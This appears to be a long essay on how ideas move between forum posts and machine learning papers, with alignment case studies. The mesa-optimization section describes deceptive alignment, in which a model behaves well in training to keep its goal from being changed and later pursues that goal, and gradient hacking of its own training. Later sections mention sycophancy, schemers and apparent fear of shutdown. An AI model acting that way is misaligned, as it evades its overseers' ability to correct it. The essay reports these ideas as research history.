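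In 1961, according to the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton went further and argued that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that it is discoveries made only once that need a special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again without access to his work.

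These arguments show that multiple discovery happens, but not how often. Ogburn and Thomas collected examples, not a random sample of inventions. Merton's claim is hard to refute, because even when a discovery has only one known discoverer, others may have been working on it and given up when they saw the published result.

Multiple discovery should be common in machine learning because many researchers use the same models and datasets and run into the same obstacles. The context-window and sparse autoencoder cases fit this pattern, since another team was working on the same idea as kaiokendev in the first case and as Anthropic in the second.

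### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 pairs of a blog or forum post and a later paper with a similar idea, and 20 of the papers derive from the post. A detector that flags 90% of the derived pairs and 5% of the others would find 18 of the 20 real cases but also raise 49 false alarms (5% of 980). Its precision would be 18/67, or about 27%, so almost three of every four accusations would be wrong.

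In general, if p is the share of pairs that are truly derived, r is the detector's recall and f is its false alarm rate, then:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The same detector can look excellent or useless depending on p:

| Derived pairs per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

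Nobody knows which row best describes machine learning. With 20 derived pairs, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.2% to reach 90% precision.

A more practical solution is to add a different kind of evidence. Before the detector runs, the odds that a pair is derived are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies these odds by 0.9/0.05, or 18, raising them to 18 to 49. The researcher could then look for signs that the paper's authors had seen the post, such as a comment one of them left under it. If such signs exist for half of the derived pairs and 5% of the others, finding one raises the odds tenfold, to 180 to 49, a probability of about 79%. But only nine of the 20 derived pairs would pass both tests.

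Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the two tests make mistakes independently. Two programs that both measure similarity will often make mistakes on the same pairs, so a flag from the second adds little evidence.

### The Wikipedia experiment

An experiment can separate influence from independent discovery by deciding at random which ideas people get to see. The strongest such experiment so far, reported in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2017), tested whether new Wikipedia articles change what scientists write. Wikipedia is a good stand-in for blog and forum posts because researchers read it but hardly ever cite it. Thompson and Hanley quote an earlier finding that only 0.01% of scientific articles cite it directly.

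Thompson and Hanley paid PhD students $100 per article to write about graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked, such as the synthesis of hydrastine. The students wrote 43 articles, and in January 2015 the researchers uploaded a randomly chosen half and held back the rest. The pages with the new material averaged over 4,400 views a month.

The withheld articles had to be written because the experiment measured influence through wording. Thompson and Hanley turned every Wikipedia article and every journal article into a list of word counts, giving rarer words more weight. They calculated the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 100% when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0% when they share no words. They compared each of the 43 articles with papers from 50 leading chemistry journals, once for the six months before the upload and once for the six months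 starting three months after it.

The effect of uploading is a difference between two differences:

effect = (uploaded after − uploaded before) − (withheld after − withheld before)

The average similarity started at about 1.48%. It then fell by 0.0255 percentage points for the withheld articles, because chemists move on to new topics and their vocabulary changes, but rose by 0.0075 points for the uploaded articles. The effect is the difference between these changes, 0.0330 points, or about 2% of the starting level. Without the withheld articles, Thompson and Hanley would have measured only the 0.0075-point rise, which is less than a quarter of the effect.

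Such a small average change can still involve many papers. By their rough estimate, each Wikipedia article influenced about 250 journal articles to some extent. They assumed that the whole effect fell on the 4% of journal articles most similar to the Wikipedia article, which gave 41 articles in Elsevier's journals. They then scaled this up using Elsevier's 16% share of the market.

The effect was largest in introductions, at 0.0275 points, and less than half that in methods sections. Chemists may use Wikipedia mainly to explain how their work fits into the field. But the follow-up ended nine months after the upload, which may have been too soon for new methods to reach print. A similar test could underestimate the influence of posts like bloc97's, whose main contribution is a method.

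The size of the effect is less certain than its direction because the circulated versions of the paper give different estimates. In the version Thompson and Hanley released in 2017, Wikipedia influenced about one in every 300 words of related journal articles. An abstract of *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* on the Innovation Growth Lab's website gives about one in 830. The figures above come from what appears to be the last revision, from August 2019, which no longer gives the result as a share of words. By then they had also cut their vocabulary from about 1.1 million words to about 550,000, which may explain part of the change.

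Some secondary findings changed between the 2017 version and the last revision. The 2017 version reports larger effects in poorer countries, apart from the very poorest, and no change in citations to the works cited in the new Wikipedia articles. The last revision reports larger effects in richer countries and about 91% more citations for those works. If the later citation result is right, a post could raise the citation counts of the papers it discusses without being cited itself. But the result covers only 107 works, and the difference was not significant in one of the three statistical models that Thompson and Hanley tried.

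The main result, a rise in similarity, is statistically significant in both full versions. This is good evidence that a free online text can change what scientists write even when they don't cite it, but it comes from a single field and about 21 articles in each group. The 45 econometrics articles in a second round got only about 100 views each per month, too few for a useful test. Thompson and Hanley also stress that they can't say whether Wikipedia influenced any particular paper.

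### Does sharing a paper on social media raise its citations?

Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with forum posts about machine learning. The closest evidence concerns tweets about a paper. It measures citations to that paper, so it can't detect readers who use the idea without citing the paper.

Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied over 8,000 papers that two popular accounts, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, shared between December 2018 and October 2023. They matched shared papers with unshared ones on nine characteristics, including year, conference or journal, topic and the authors' citation records. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

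AK and Komatsuzaki presumably pick papers that look promising, and such papers might have attracted more citations anyway. Weissburg and colleagues checked for this by comparing conference reviewers' scores. Only 939 of 7,222 pairs had scores for both papers, but those pairs showed no significant difference in quality.

They also used the scores to correct their estimate. Sharing a paper should not change its review scores, so any gap in scores between shared and unshared papers suggests a difference in quality that the matching missed. Their estimate subtracts this gap:

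effect = (C₁ − R₁) − (C₀ − R₀)

Suppose that 60% of shared papers and 45% of unshared papers have high citation counts, while 52% of shared papers and 48% of unshared papers have high review scores. The raw gap in citations is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 4-point gap in review scores gives a corrected effect of 11 points.

In the real data, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the top half by citations before the correction. The effect shrank after the correction but stayed above zero at every threshold tested. This is fairly good evidence for some effect, but it depends on review scores reflecting whatever attracts both influencers and later authors. Reviewers may give little credit for a striking demonstration or convenient code, for example, and some may have seen the influencers' messages before scoring the papers.

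A randomized test found a much smaller effect on citations. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) tweeted about papers from their own accounts, which had about 15,000 followers on average at the start. Each of the 11 scientists chose a life science journal. Ten times, the coordinator picked five of that journal's new papers at random, and the scientist tweeted about one and ignored the other four. This gave 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls.

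In the five journals with download data, people downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet. After three years, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in Web of Science and 12% more in Google Scholar, but neither difference was statistically significant. Branch and colleagues calculated that they would have needed at least 770 tweeted papers to detect an effect of that size in Web of Science and at least 330 in Google Scholar, so their result is compatible with either a small increase or none.

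Smaller trials have had similar results. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, 89 articles that a journal promoted with one message averaged 5.35 citations after two years, compared with 7.09 for 88 others. That difference could easily be chance. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* reports that promotion increased online attention to 80 articles but did not significantly change their citations after about a year. A few earlier trials reported gains, but Branch and colleagues note that critics have disputed the statistics in two of them.

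Small samples can't explain the whole disagreement with Weissburg and colleagues. AK's papers had about 70% more citations than their matches, and Branch's experiment would almost certainly have detected an increase that large. Two other explanations seem more likely, and both may be partly right.

One possible explanation is that the influencers' choice of papers still accounts for much of the difference, despite the matching and the correction. Branch and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing papers at random.

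The other possibility is that the influencers' messages really have more effect. AK and Komatsuzaki have far larger audiences, and half of the papers they shared had been on arXiv for less than a day. Machine learning researchers also use X heavily and publish quickly. A typical tweet in Branch's experiment led to only 18 clicks on the paper, and many of those readers were probably not scientists. An experiment in which AK shared a random half of a list of suitable papers could settle the question.

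### What happens when the inputs are known?

When a language model is the author, a researcher can control exactly what text it receives before it writes. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (October 2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of eight papers and had them propose research ideas. The study covers 45,000 ideas from ten models on 15 machine learning topics.

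To measure a paper's influence on an idea, they removed that paper from the eight and had the model reprocess the same text. At each token, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to every possible next token with and without the paper. The score for paper k on part c of an idea is the average change:

A(k, c) = average over the tokens in c of JS(π, π₋ₖ)

Here π is the model's set of probabilities with all eight papers, and π₋ₖ is the set without paper k. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they differ more.

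Wang and colleagues scored four parts of each idea: its motivation, core idea, approach and plan for testing. In 79.3% of ideas, just one or two of the eight papers had the highest scores across all four parts. In one proposal, a paper on linguistic theory most influenced the motivation, while a paper on the internal workings of language models most influenced the core idea and approach, so a search for a single source would have missed one of them.

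The experiment also produced something like multiple discovery. Ideas that a model generated from the same eight papers resembled each other more than ideas it generated from the topic alone did. Two such ideas could look as if one had been copied from the other, although neither was used to generate the other.

Measurements of influence disagree even when the inputs are known. When the researchers asked a model to name its sources after it had written an idea, its answer included the paper with the highest influence score for 77.6% of the idea's parts. In one case, GLM-4 built its approach on a method from a paper that accounted for 83% of the influence score, then named three other papers. People also found the task hard, with a correlation of only 0.36 between human raters.

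The scores favored the first paper in the list, which received between 21.7% and 34.5% of the total influence even after the researchers shuffled the order. An equal split among the eight papers would have given it 12.5%. Removing one paper at a time can also miss an idea that appears in two papers, because the model can still get it from the other. Wang and colleagues caution that the scores measure changes in a model's predictions and don't establish where an idea came from.

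Nobody can remove a post from a human researcher's memory and have her write the paper again. But these results suggest that a list of what an author read would not be enough to identify the source of an idea, and that if she doesn't mention a source, that is weak evidence that she didn't use it.

### Can timing reveal a missing link?

Timing can suggest who influences whom when the same order repeats many times. In *Tracking Information Epidemics in Blogspace*, Adar and Adamic (2005) followed web addresses as they spread from blog to blog. Links between blogs sometimes showed the route. When they didn't, Adar and Adamic used past timing. If one blog had repeatedly mentioned the same pages soon after another, it had probably found the next one there too.

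Gomez-Rodriguez, Leskovec and Krause (2010) developed a more general method, the NetInf algorithm, in *Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence*. It needs only a list of which sites mentioned each item and when. It assumes that an item is less likely to have passed directly from site i to site j the longer the gap between their mentions. In one version, the likelihood is proportional to:

e^(−(tⱼ − tᵢ)/α)

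Here tᵢ and tⱼ are the times of the two mentions, and α sets how fast the likelihood falls. The algorithm starts with no links between sites. It then adds the link that best helps explain all the observed times, and repeats this until it reaches a set number of links. Gomez-Rodriguez and his coauthors proved that this method achieves at least 63% of the improvement of the best possible set of links. They applied it to about 170 million blog posts and news articles from a single year.

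Suppose an invented blogger, Ruth Okell, and a university team's blog both covered the same 40 new topics, and the team covered 34 of them within a week after she did. That pattern is much more informative than a single match would be. But both may read the same daily list of arXiv papers, and Okell may simply write faster. NetInf allows for items from outside the data but treats them as rare, so a regular outside source that reaches Okell first would look like influence from her.

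Timing is probably more useful for finding which blogs or forums tend to be early on many topics than for tracing one paper's idea. A blogger may influence a given team only once, which leaves no pattern to learn from. The delay before a paper comes out can also vary from weeks to many months, and conference deadlines make unrelated papers appear together.

### A scale of evidence

The table ranks the evidence that might connect one post to one paper, from weakest to strongest.

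| Evidence | What it looks like | What could still explain the similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | The post appeared before the paper's first version | Independent discovery or a common source |
| Specific similarity | Both contain the same arbitrary choices or the same mistake | A common source |
| Access | A footnote, comment or acknowledgment shows that the authors knew of the post | The authors read it after they had the idea |
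| Dated change | Drafts or code show that the idea entered the project soon after the authors read the post | A second source at about the same time |
| Admission | The authors say that they took the idea from the post | A faulty memory or excessive courtesy |

Shared mistakes are especially useful evidence. If Okell writes that a test has 1,172 questions when it has 1,127, and the university team's paper repeats the wrong number, the two texts are very probably connected, though both may have copied the mistake from a third source.

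On this scale, the footnote in *Code Llama* is evidence of access, and the credit Cunningham and colleagues gave to the Conjecture post is an admission.

An admission can settle where one paper's idea came from, but not how often posts influence papers. A randomized trial can measure that frequency without identifying the source of each paper's idea, so it doesn't fit on this scale.

### How a trial with forum posts could work

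A trial could follow Thompson and Hanley's design. Researchers would write short posts, each with one specific idea that a literature search had not found in earlier work. The organizers would publish a random half on a forum such as LessWrong immediately and the rest a year later, so that no idea was withheld permanently. They would store a dated copy of every withheld post, and its author would agree not to discuss it.

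Researchers could publish some posts, withhold others for a year, and then have judges who did not know which posts had appeared search new arXiv papers for each idea. Matches to the withheld posts would show how often other people arrive at the same idea independently, a figure nobody has for machine learning. Matches to the published posts would include both independent discoveries and influence.

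Suppose 10% of withheld ideas and 20% of published ones appear in a paper within a year. With 200 posts in each group, that would be 20 withheld ideas and 40 published ones. About 20 of the 40 would then have appeared because of the post, so a typical match to a published post would have about an even chance of being influence. A trial of that size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If publication raised the rate to 30%, about 60 posts in each group would give the same chance of detecting it.

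Finding 400 new ideas worth testing would be the hardest part and would cost far more than $100 per idea. As the econometrics articles showed, the posts would also need readers, so the organizers should record views and run a small pilot first. They should leave out anything urgent, such as a newly found security flaw, because a year's delay could do harm.

An easier trial could use existing posts. The editors of a newsletter could list 400 suitable posts and feature a random half. Nobody would have to withhold anything, but the trial would measure only the effect of extra attention. Branch's results suggest that this effect could be small, so 400 posts might not be enough to detect it.

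## What has alignment research taken from posts?

Posts have given alignment researchers names for problems, hypotheses about how AI systems might behave, at least one tool and some research plans. In the best-documented cases, the first papers credit the posts. Many of the ideas also had academic forerunners, so a post's contribution was often a clearer name or a simpler method.

### How much of the field is on forums?

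In the fullest count of alignment writing, from 2022, Kirchner and colleagues collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv. They gathered the posts in March, before ChatGPT came out, so the figures describe a much smaller field than today's.

The ratio depends heavily on how one looks for papers. Kirchner and colleagues began with hand-compiled reading lists, mostly from 2020 or earlier. Papers seemed to become scarce after 2019 while posts kept multiplying, so the researchers suspected they had missed some papers. They trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the non-alignment papers they cite. Given one paper of each kind, it scored the alignment paper higher about three times in four. They ran it on arXiv's main AI category and kept every paper that scored above 75%.

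This added 4,621 papers, which brings the ratio of papers to posts to about five to two. The classifier makes so many mistakes that many of the added papers are probably about other subjects, so the true ratio is likely somewhere between the ratios with and without them.

Kirchner and colleagues also mapped the topics of the posts and papers. They used SPECTER, an embedding model for scientific papers, to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Not every post has an abstract, so for posts they could use the first few paragraphs instead. They then sorted the documents into five groups with k-means, which starts with five points, assigns each document to the nearest point, moves each point to the average position of its documents, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

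The researchers, not the program, chose the groups' names after looking at who wrote most in each one and which words came up often.

| Group | Documents | Subject | Mostly found on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Basic concepts and formal theory | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | 670 | Working out what people want and keeping AI systems from acting against it | Alignment Forum |
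| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by trial and error | arXiv |
| AI governance | 383 | How humanity can manage the arrival of advanced AI | Alignment Forum |

Theory was therefore mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. This split is believable, but the method may exaggerate it. Posts open differently from abstracts, so the program may have grouped some documents by style. The group sizes are also approximate, since the five groups total 3,201 documents and the two sources only 2,845. Kirchner and colleagues admit that the choice of five groups was partly subjective.

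Conferences have published far more safety research since then. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of these papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers from their titles and abstracts. The share grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

Theory papers are still rare at these conferences. Only 27 of the 2,328 papers were about agent foundations, the topic closest to Kirchner's largest group, while 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

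The conference count leaves out posts, so it can't show how much of this research began on forums. It does suggest that the authors have changed. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a confirmed link to a known safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose full text was available. Newcomers may read the forums less than earlier authors did, in which case posts would influence a smaller share of papers now, but this is a guess. Finding out what a paper took from a post requires looking at individual cases.

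### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop working once people use it to control something. If a school rewards teachers for their students' test scores, for example, the scores may rise without the students learning more. On 30 December 2017, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the theory of AI alignment, published "Goodhart Taxonomy" on LessWrong. He argued that at least four mechanisms can cause this failure.

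Suppose that a basketball coach wants skilled players but chooses them by height:

- In the regressional kind, the tallest candidate is probably not the best player, because height predicts skill only roughly.
- In the extremal kind, the coach finds someone so tall that a medical condition makes it hard for him to play.
- In the causal kind, the coach gives the players thick-soled shoes, which make them taller but no better.
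- In the adversarial kind, candidates learn of the rule and lie about their height.

David Manheim, who had written about the problem in 2016, commented under the post, offering to help formalize it. Less than three months after the post, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) developed the four kinds at greater length. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the post and describe their paper as expanding on it. In *New paper* (2018), an announcement on MIRI's blog, Garrabrant wrote that Manheim had "helped write up my taxonomy as a paper."

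The paper adds equations and finer divisions. For the regressional kind, it writes the measure M as the true goal G plus random noise. If G and the noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, a standard result gives the value of G to expect for a given M:

E[G | M] = M × σ²(G) / (σ²(G) + σ²(noise))

Here σ² is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity varies. If the goal and the noise have equal variance, a candidate who scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, and one who scores 6 has an expected true value of 3. The coach should still take the candidate with the higher score, but higher scores overstate the true value by more.

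Manheim and Garrabrant divide the other kinds further. Extreme values can cause trouble either because the original rule was too simple or because the rule changes at the extremes. Causal failures come in three forms, depending on where someone intervenes. The adversarial cases include "cobra effects," named after a story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

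A forum critique, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that the regressional one doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The paper partly addresses both points by splitting the adversarial category into several cases and acknowledging in a footnote that the four categories do not match what Goodhart and others first discussed.

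Later authors mostly credit the paper. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, attributes the four mechanisms to Manheim and Garrabrant. So does *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), which summarizes them for readers interested in how companies use metrics. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), a mathematical treatment, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) also cite the paper.

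Counting citations to the post would therefore miss much of its influence. Garrabrant loses little credit, because he is an author of both works.

### Mesa-optimization and deceptive alignment

Training a neural network is a search in which a program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to find settings that score well on some objective. The trained network might itself work by searching, for example by comparing possible plans and choosing the one that scores best on an objective of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, called this mesa-optimization, from a Greek word for "below" that they use as the opposite of "meta."

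"Risks from Learned Optimization" mainly warns that the goal a model learns could differ from the goal it was trained on. The paper compares this to evolution, which selected people for having surviving descendants but produced people who care about other things and may decide not to have children. In its toy example, an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in a maze. If every door in training is red, the agent might learn to look for red things, and nobody would notice until it met a blue door and a red object that was not a door.

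Hubinger and colleagues used the term "inner alignment problem" for the task of matching the network's goal to the training objective. The outer alignment problem is matching that objective to what the programmers want.

Deceptive alignment is a more worrying version. Suppose the agent wants red things but understands that it is in training and that its trainers reward it for reaching doors. It might then head for doors so that training doesn't change its preference, and go after red things once nobody can change it. The paper presents this as speculation and calls for research into when it would happen.

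The authors also published the work on the Alignment Forum as a series of posts called *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which they describe as a version of the paper with one post for each section. The posts and the paper are two editions of the same work, and neither influenced the other in the usual sense. The series is dated 31 May 2019 and the paper 11 June, so a program that compared dates would misleadingly place the posts first. The repository holding the paper's source files dates from 12 February, according to the *mesa-optimization* page on Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of public software.

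The paper draws on earlier posts by other people and cites them. Eight of its 35 references are blog posts, forum posts or wiki pages. One is Daniel Filan's 2018 blog post on bottle caps, which the paper uses for an example in its opening pages. A cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. Four more are posts by Paul Christiano. Three of them, from between 2016 and early 2019, discuss related dangers, and the fourth is a later post on worst-case guarantees.

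The most direct forerunner of Hubinger and colleagues' paper is Eliezer Yudkowsky's wiki page on "optimization daemons," an earlier name for much the same problem. They cite the page but say they hope to replace its framework, which they call potentially misleading because it makes the systems sound too human. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, Hubinger said that one aim of the paper was to create terminology. The paper includes a glossary, which is unusual in machine learning.

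One idea then went from the paper back to the forum. A footnote in the paper suggests that a deceptive network might "hack" its own training by making itself work badly whenever training began to change its goal. In October 2019, Hubinger expanded the footnote into a LessWrong post, "Gradient hacking." *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites that post, along with several others and an entry from a forum member's "shortform," a page for brief notes. Authors can evidently now cite very informal writing when their likely readers know the forum.

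### The logit lens

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers, and each one updates a list of 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a matrix to get 50,257 scores, called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

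In August 2020, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist tried applying this last step early. The post, *interpreting GPT*, calls the method the logit lens. In its simplest form, the scores at layer ℓ are:

logits(ℓ) = W h(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the list of numbers after layer ℓ, and W is the matrix the model normally uses only at the end. The method needs no training and only a few lines of code.

The predictions generally became more sensible from layer to layer, and were often good well before the final layer. In one example, the text breaks off after the "aut" in "autoregressive." The early layers predict "oreceptor," to make "autoreceptor," and the later layers converge on "oregressive."

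Papers began to use the logit lens in 2022. In March 2023, 31 months after the post, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues released a paper on improving the method, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They credit nostalgebraist with introducing the logit lens, cite the post, and thank its author for discussions that led to the paper.

Belrose and colleagues found that the lens fails on many models. nostalgebraist had already reported in 2021 that it worked poorly on the GPT-Neo models and had tried a partial fix. On BLOOM and a small version of OPT, the lens's top guess in more than half of the layers was often the last token the model had read. The lens also favored some words over others. In GPT-Neo this bias was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers, by a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. By the same measure, the final outputs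 of two models of very different sizes differed by only 0.0068 bits.

A likely reason is that the layers store information in somewhat different formats, while the matrix W expects the last layer's format. The tuned lens adds a translation for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and list of numbers b. The researchers train both so that the translated numbers give predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones.

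This made the predictions more accurate and less biased. Belrose and colleagues also erased different parts of the information in one layer of a small model and measured the effects. The parts whose removal most changed the tuned lens's predictions also tended to be those whose removal most changed the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89), which suggests that the lens relies on information the model uses.

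The researchers also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, hidden instructions that make a model ignore its task. It was nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, but it clearly beat a simpler existing method on only one. The tuned lens improved on the post's method, but it was not obviously the best tool for detecting prompt injections.

The original lens remains popular. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls it the most prominent technique of its type. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) uses the original lens, and *LLM Microscope* (2025) uses both the original and the tuned lens. Both papers cite the post and the tuned lens paper. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, cites nostalgebraist for the method and its limits. *Agentic Large Language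 Models* (2026), a book, describes the lens as highly informative for the last third of a network but often unreadable in the early layers.

Six years after the post, many authors still name the method's source, which is the opposite of obliteration by incorporation. The method has a distinctive name and a single origin, and the tuned lens paper refers readers to the post. But these works are not a random sample, because people tend to find them by searching for the method or its author. Nobody seems to have counted the papers that use the lens without citing anyone.

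Credit can also be vague. A teaching chapter from Bau Lab, a university research group, links to the post but attributes the method to an "anonymous blog post." The post's author has written for years as nostalgebraist, a pseudonym the chapter could have cited.

Researchers still use the method, but later results have limited some of the post's theory. nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 converts its input almost at once into something that looks like a prediction, and that the early layers almost never resemble the input. The results for BLOOM and OPT show that this doesn't hold for every model, at least when measured with the same lens. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for people without a technical background, warns that the lens shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model will output or what information it relies on. The original post gives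 a milder version of this warning.

### Simulators and sycophants

Two further cases concern ways of describing how language models behave. On 2 September 2022, a LessWrong user called janus published "Simulators." In it, janus argues that a model such as GPT-3 is more like a simulator than a single character with its own goals. The model can continue any text and so produce many characters, which janus calls simulacra. These could include a helpful assistant and a liar.

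In May 2023, almost nine months later, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds released a preprint called "Role play with large language models," which *Nature* published that November. They suggest that it can help to think of a chatbot as playing a part when it seems to deceive someone or to fear being shut down. They use the words "simulator" and "simulacra," and they cite janus's post.

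The other case began in September 2021, when Ajeya Cotra wrote about alignment for Cold Takes, a blog for general readers. She described three kinds of model that training might produce. "Saints" do what people want, "sycophants" do whatever earns approval, and "schemers" pursue goals of their own. Sycophants are a problem because people can't always tell a good answer from one that merely pleases them.

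In December 2022, 15 months later, Ethan Perez and a large group of coauthors, mostly at Anthropic, published early measurements of what they called sycophancy. They had models answer questions from users who first described themselves, and found that larger models were more likely to repeat the user's views back. This is narrower than Cotra's idea, because the experiment measured one kind of behavior, which could have causes other than the motives she described. For example, a model trained on ordinary conversations might echo people's opinions because speakers in those conversations often agree.

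### Would the papers have appeared anyway?

The table sorts the five cases by what they contributed.

| Case | Kind of contribution | Post | Paper | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of Goodhart's law | Named problems | December 2017 | March 2018 | Under three months |
| Mesa-optimization and deceptive alignment | A named problem and a hypothesis | May 2019 | June 2019 | Under two weeks |
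| Sycophants | A named problem | September 2021 | December 2022 | 15 months |
| Simulators | A hypothesis | September 2022 | May 2023 | Almost nine months |
| Logit lens, to the tuned lens | A tool | August 2020 | March 2023 | 31 months |

The gap between post and paper is shortest in the two cases where an author of the post also wrote the paper. An author who already has the idea may only need to write it up, while other people have to find the post, see a use for it and run experiments. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a search limited to papers from the year after a post would mostly find people developing their own posts.

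Posts have also supplied research agendas, which are plans for a whole line of work. *Embedded Agency* is about how to reason about an agent that is part of the world it acts on. It appeared on the Alignment Forum as a series of illustrated posts in late 2018, a few months before the arXiv version. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites online essays from 2025 on how people might safely hand alignment research over to AI systems. An agenda is the hardest kind of contribution to trace, because a researcher can follow one for years without using any particular sentence or method from it.

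The Goodhart paper is an expanded version of the post and would almost certainly not exist without it. However, Manheim was already writing about metrics and might well have produced a different classification by himself.

The evidence suggests that other researchers would have found something similar to the logit lens fairly soon. In December 2020, four months after the post, Mor Geva and three colleagues released a paper that used a model's output matrix to translate parts of its layers into words. More than one team also had the idea behind the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues mention a paper by Din and others, released at about the same time, with what they call a relatively similar method. Still, the post probably made the logit lens popular earlier and gave it a name.

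Similarly, Shanahan and his coauthors could have based an account of role play on work other than "Simulators," though probably not with the same vocabulary. In December 2022, three months after janus published the post, Jacob Andreas argued in "Language Models as Agent Models" that a language model can represent the beliefs and goals of whoever might have written a text. His idea overlaps with janus's but isn't the same.

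Without Cotra, somebody would also have noticed that chatbots flatter people, because millions of users would have run into it. Cotra contributed an early prediction and a memorable word. The prediction may have been more valuable, since it came before chatbots were in wide use and gave researchers a reason to look for flattery.

Mesa-optimization is the hardest case to judge. The researchers who introduced the term belonged to the community that had been discussing "daemons" for years, and they cite that discussion as the previous work on the subject. Researchers elsewhere were studying parts of the problem, but it's not clear that any of them would have combined those parts in 2019. The forums may have contributed most here, through several years of conversation rather than any single post.

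### What did forums take from academic work?

Ideas also move from academic research into posts, so a history that started with the posts would give them too much credit. Goodhart, an economist, stated his law in 1975. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) says that the social scientist Donald Campbell noticed the problem first and that Goodhart then did so independently. The 2018 paper likewise says that Campbell's version arguably came first. Garrabrant's post distinguished several ways in which measures fail under pressure, without claiming to have discovered that they fail.

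Some of those ways were already known. The regressional kind is a case of regression to the mean, as Garrabrant himself pointed out. Francis Galton described this effect in the 1880s, when he found that people chosen for an extreme result on one measure tend to be less extreme on another. Gregory Lewis had also discussed much the same effect in a 2014 LessWrong post, "Why the tails come apart," which the 2018 paper cites. A reader who came across all three names could mistake them for separate discoveries.

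Hubinger and colleagues discuss at length several academic ideas related to mesa-optimization. In 2018, Jan Leike and others had described a "reward-result gap" between the reward a system is trained on and the goal its behavior suggests, and Hubinger and colleagues call their own problem a kind of reward-result gap. Researchers who try to infer goals from behavior already knew that the same behavior can fit many goals, which is why nobody can tell from the training maze whether the agent is pursuing doors or red things. Two papers from 2016 had reported networks that seemed to run learning procedures of their own. Deceptive alignment also resembles the "treacherous turn" in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough not to need to.

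Mesa-optimization was new in how it combined these ideas. Leike's gap doesn't require the network to search for anything, and the 2016 papers were not about hidden goals. Calling mesa-optimization a mere renaming of any one of them would be the mistake Merton called adumbrationism.

The logit lens comes closest to a real reinvention. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio had trained a separate classifier on each layer of an image network to see how well that layer could predict the answer. nostalgebraist wrote that the observation about GPT-2 was one "which I have not seen made elsewhere," an honest statement about one person's reading that stopped short of claiming to be first. nostalgebraist's method also had a useful difference, since it reused a matrix the model already had instead of training something new for every layer.

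The tuned lens combines the two approaches. From the post, it takes the idea of keeping the model's own output step, so its translation matrix for one layer of the largest GPT-2 needs only 1,600 × 1,600 numbers, or about 2.6 million. A separate output matrix for that layer would contain 50,257 × 1,600, or about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that the larger matrices took considerably longer to train and often gave worse predictions.

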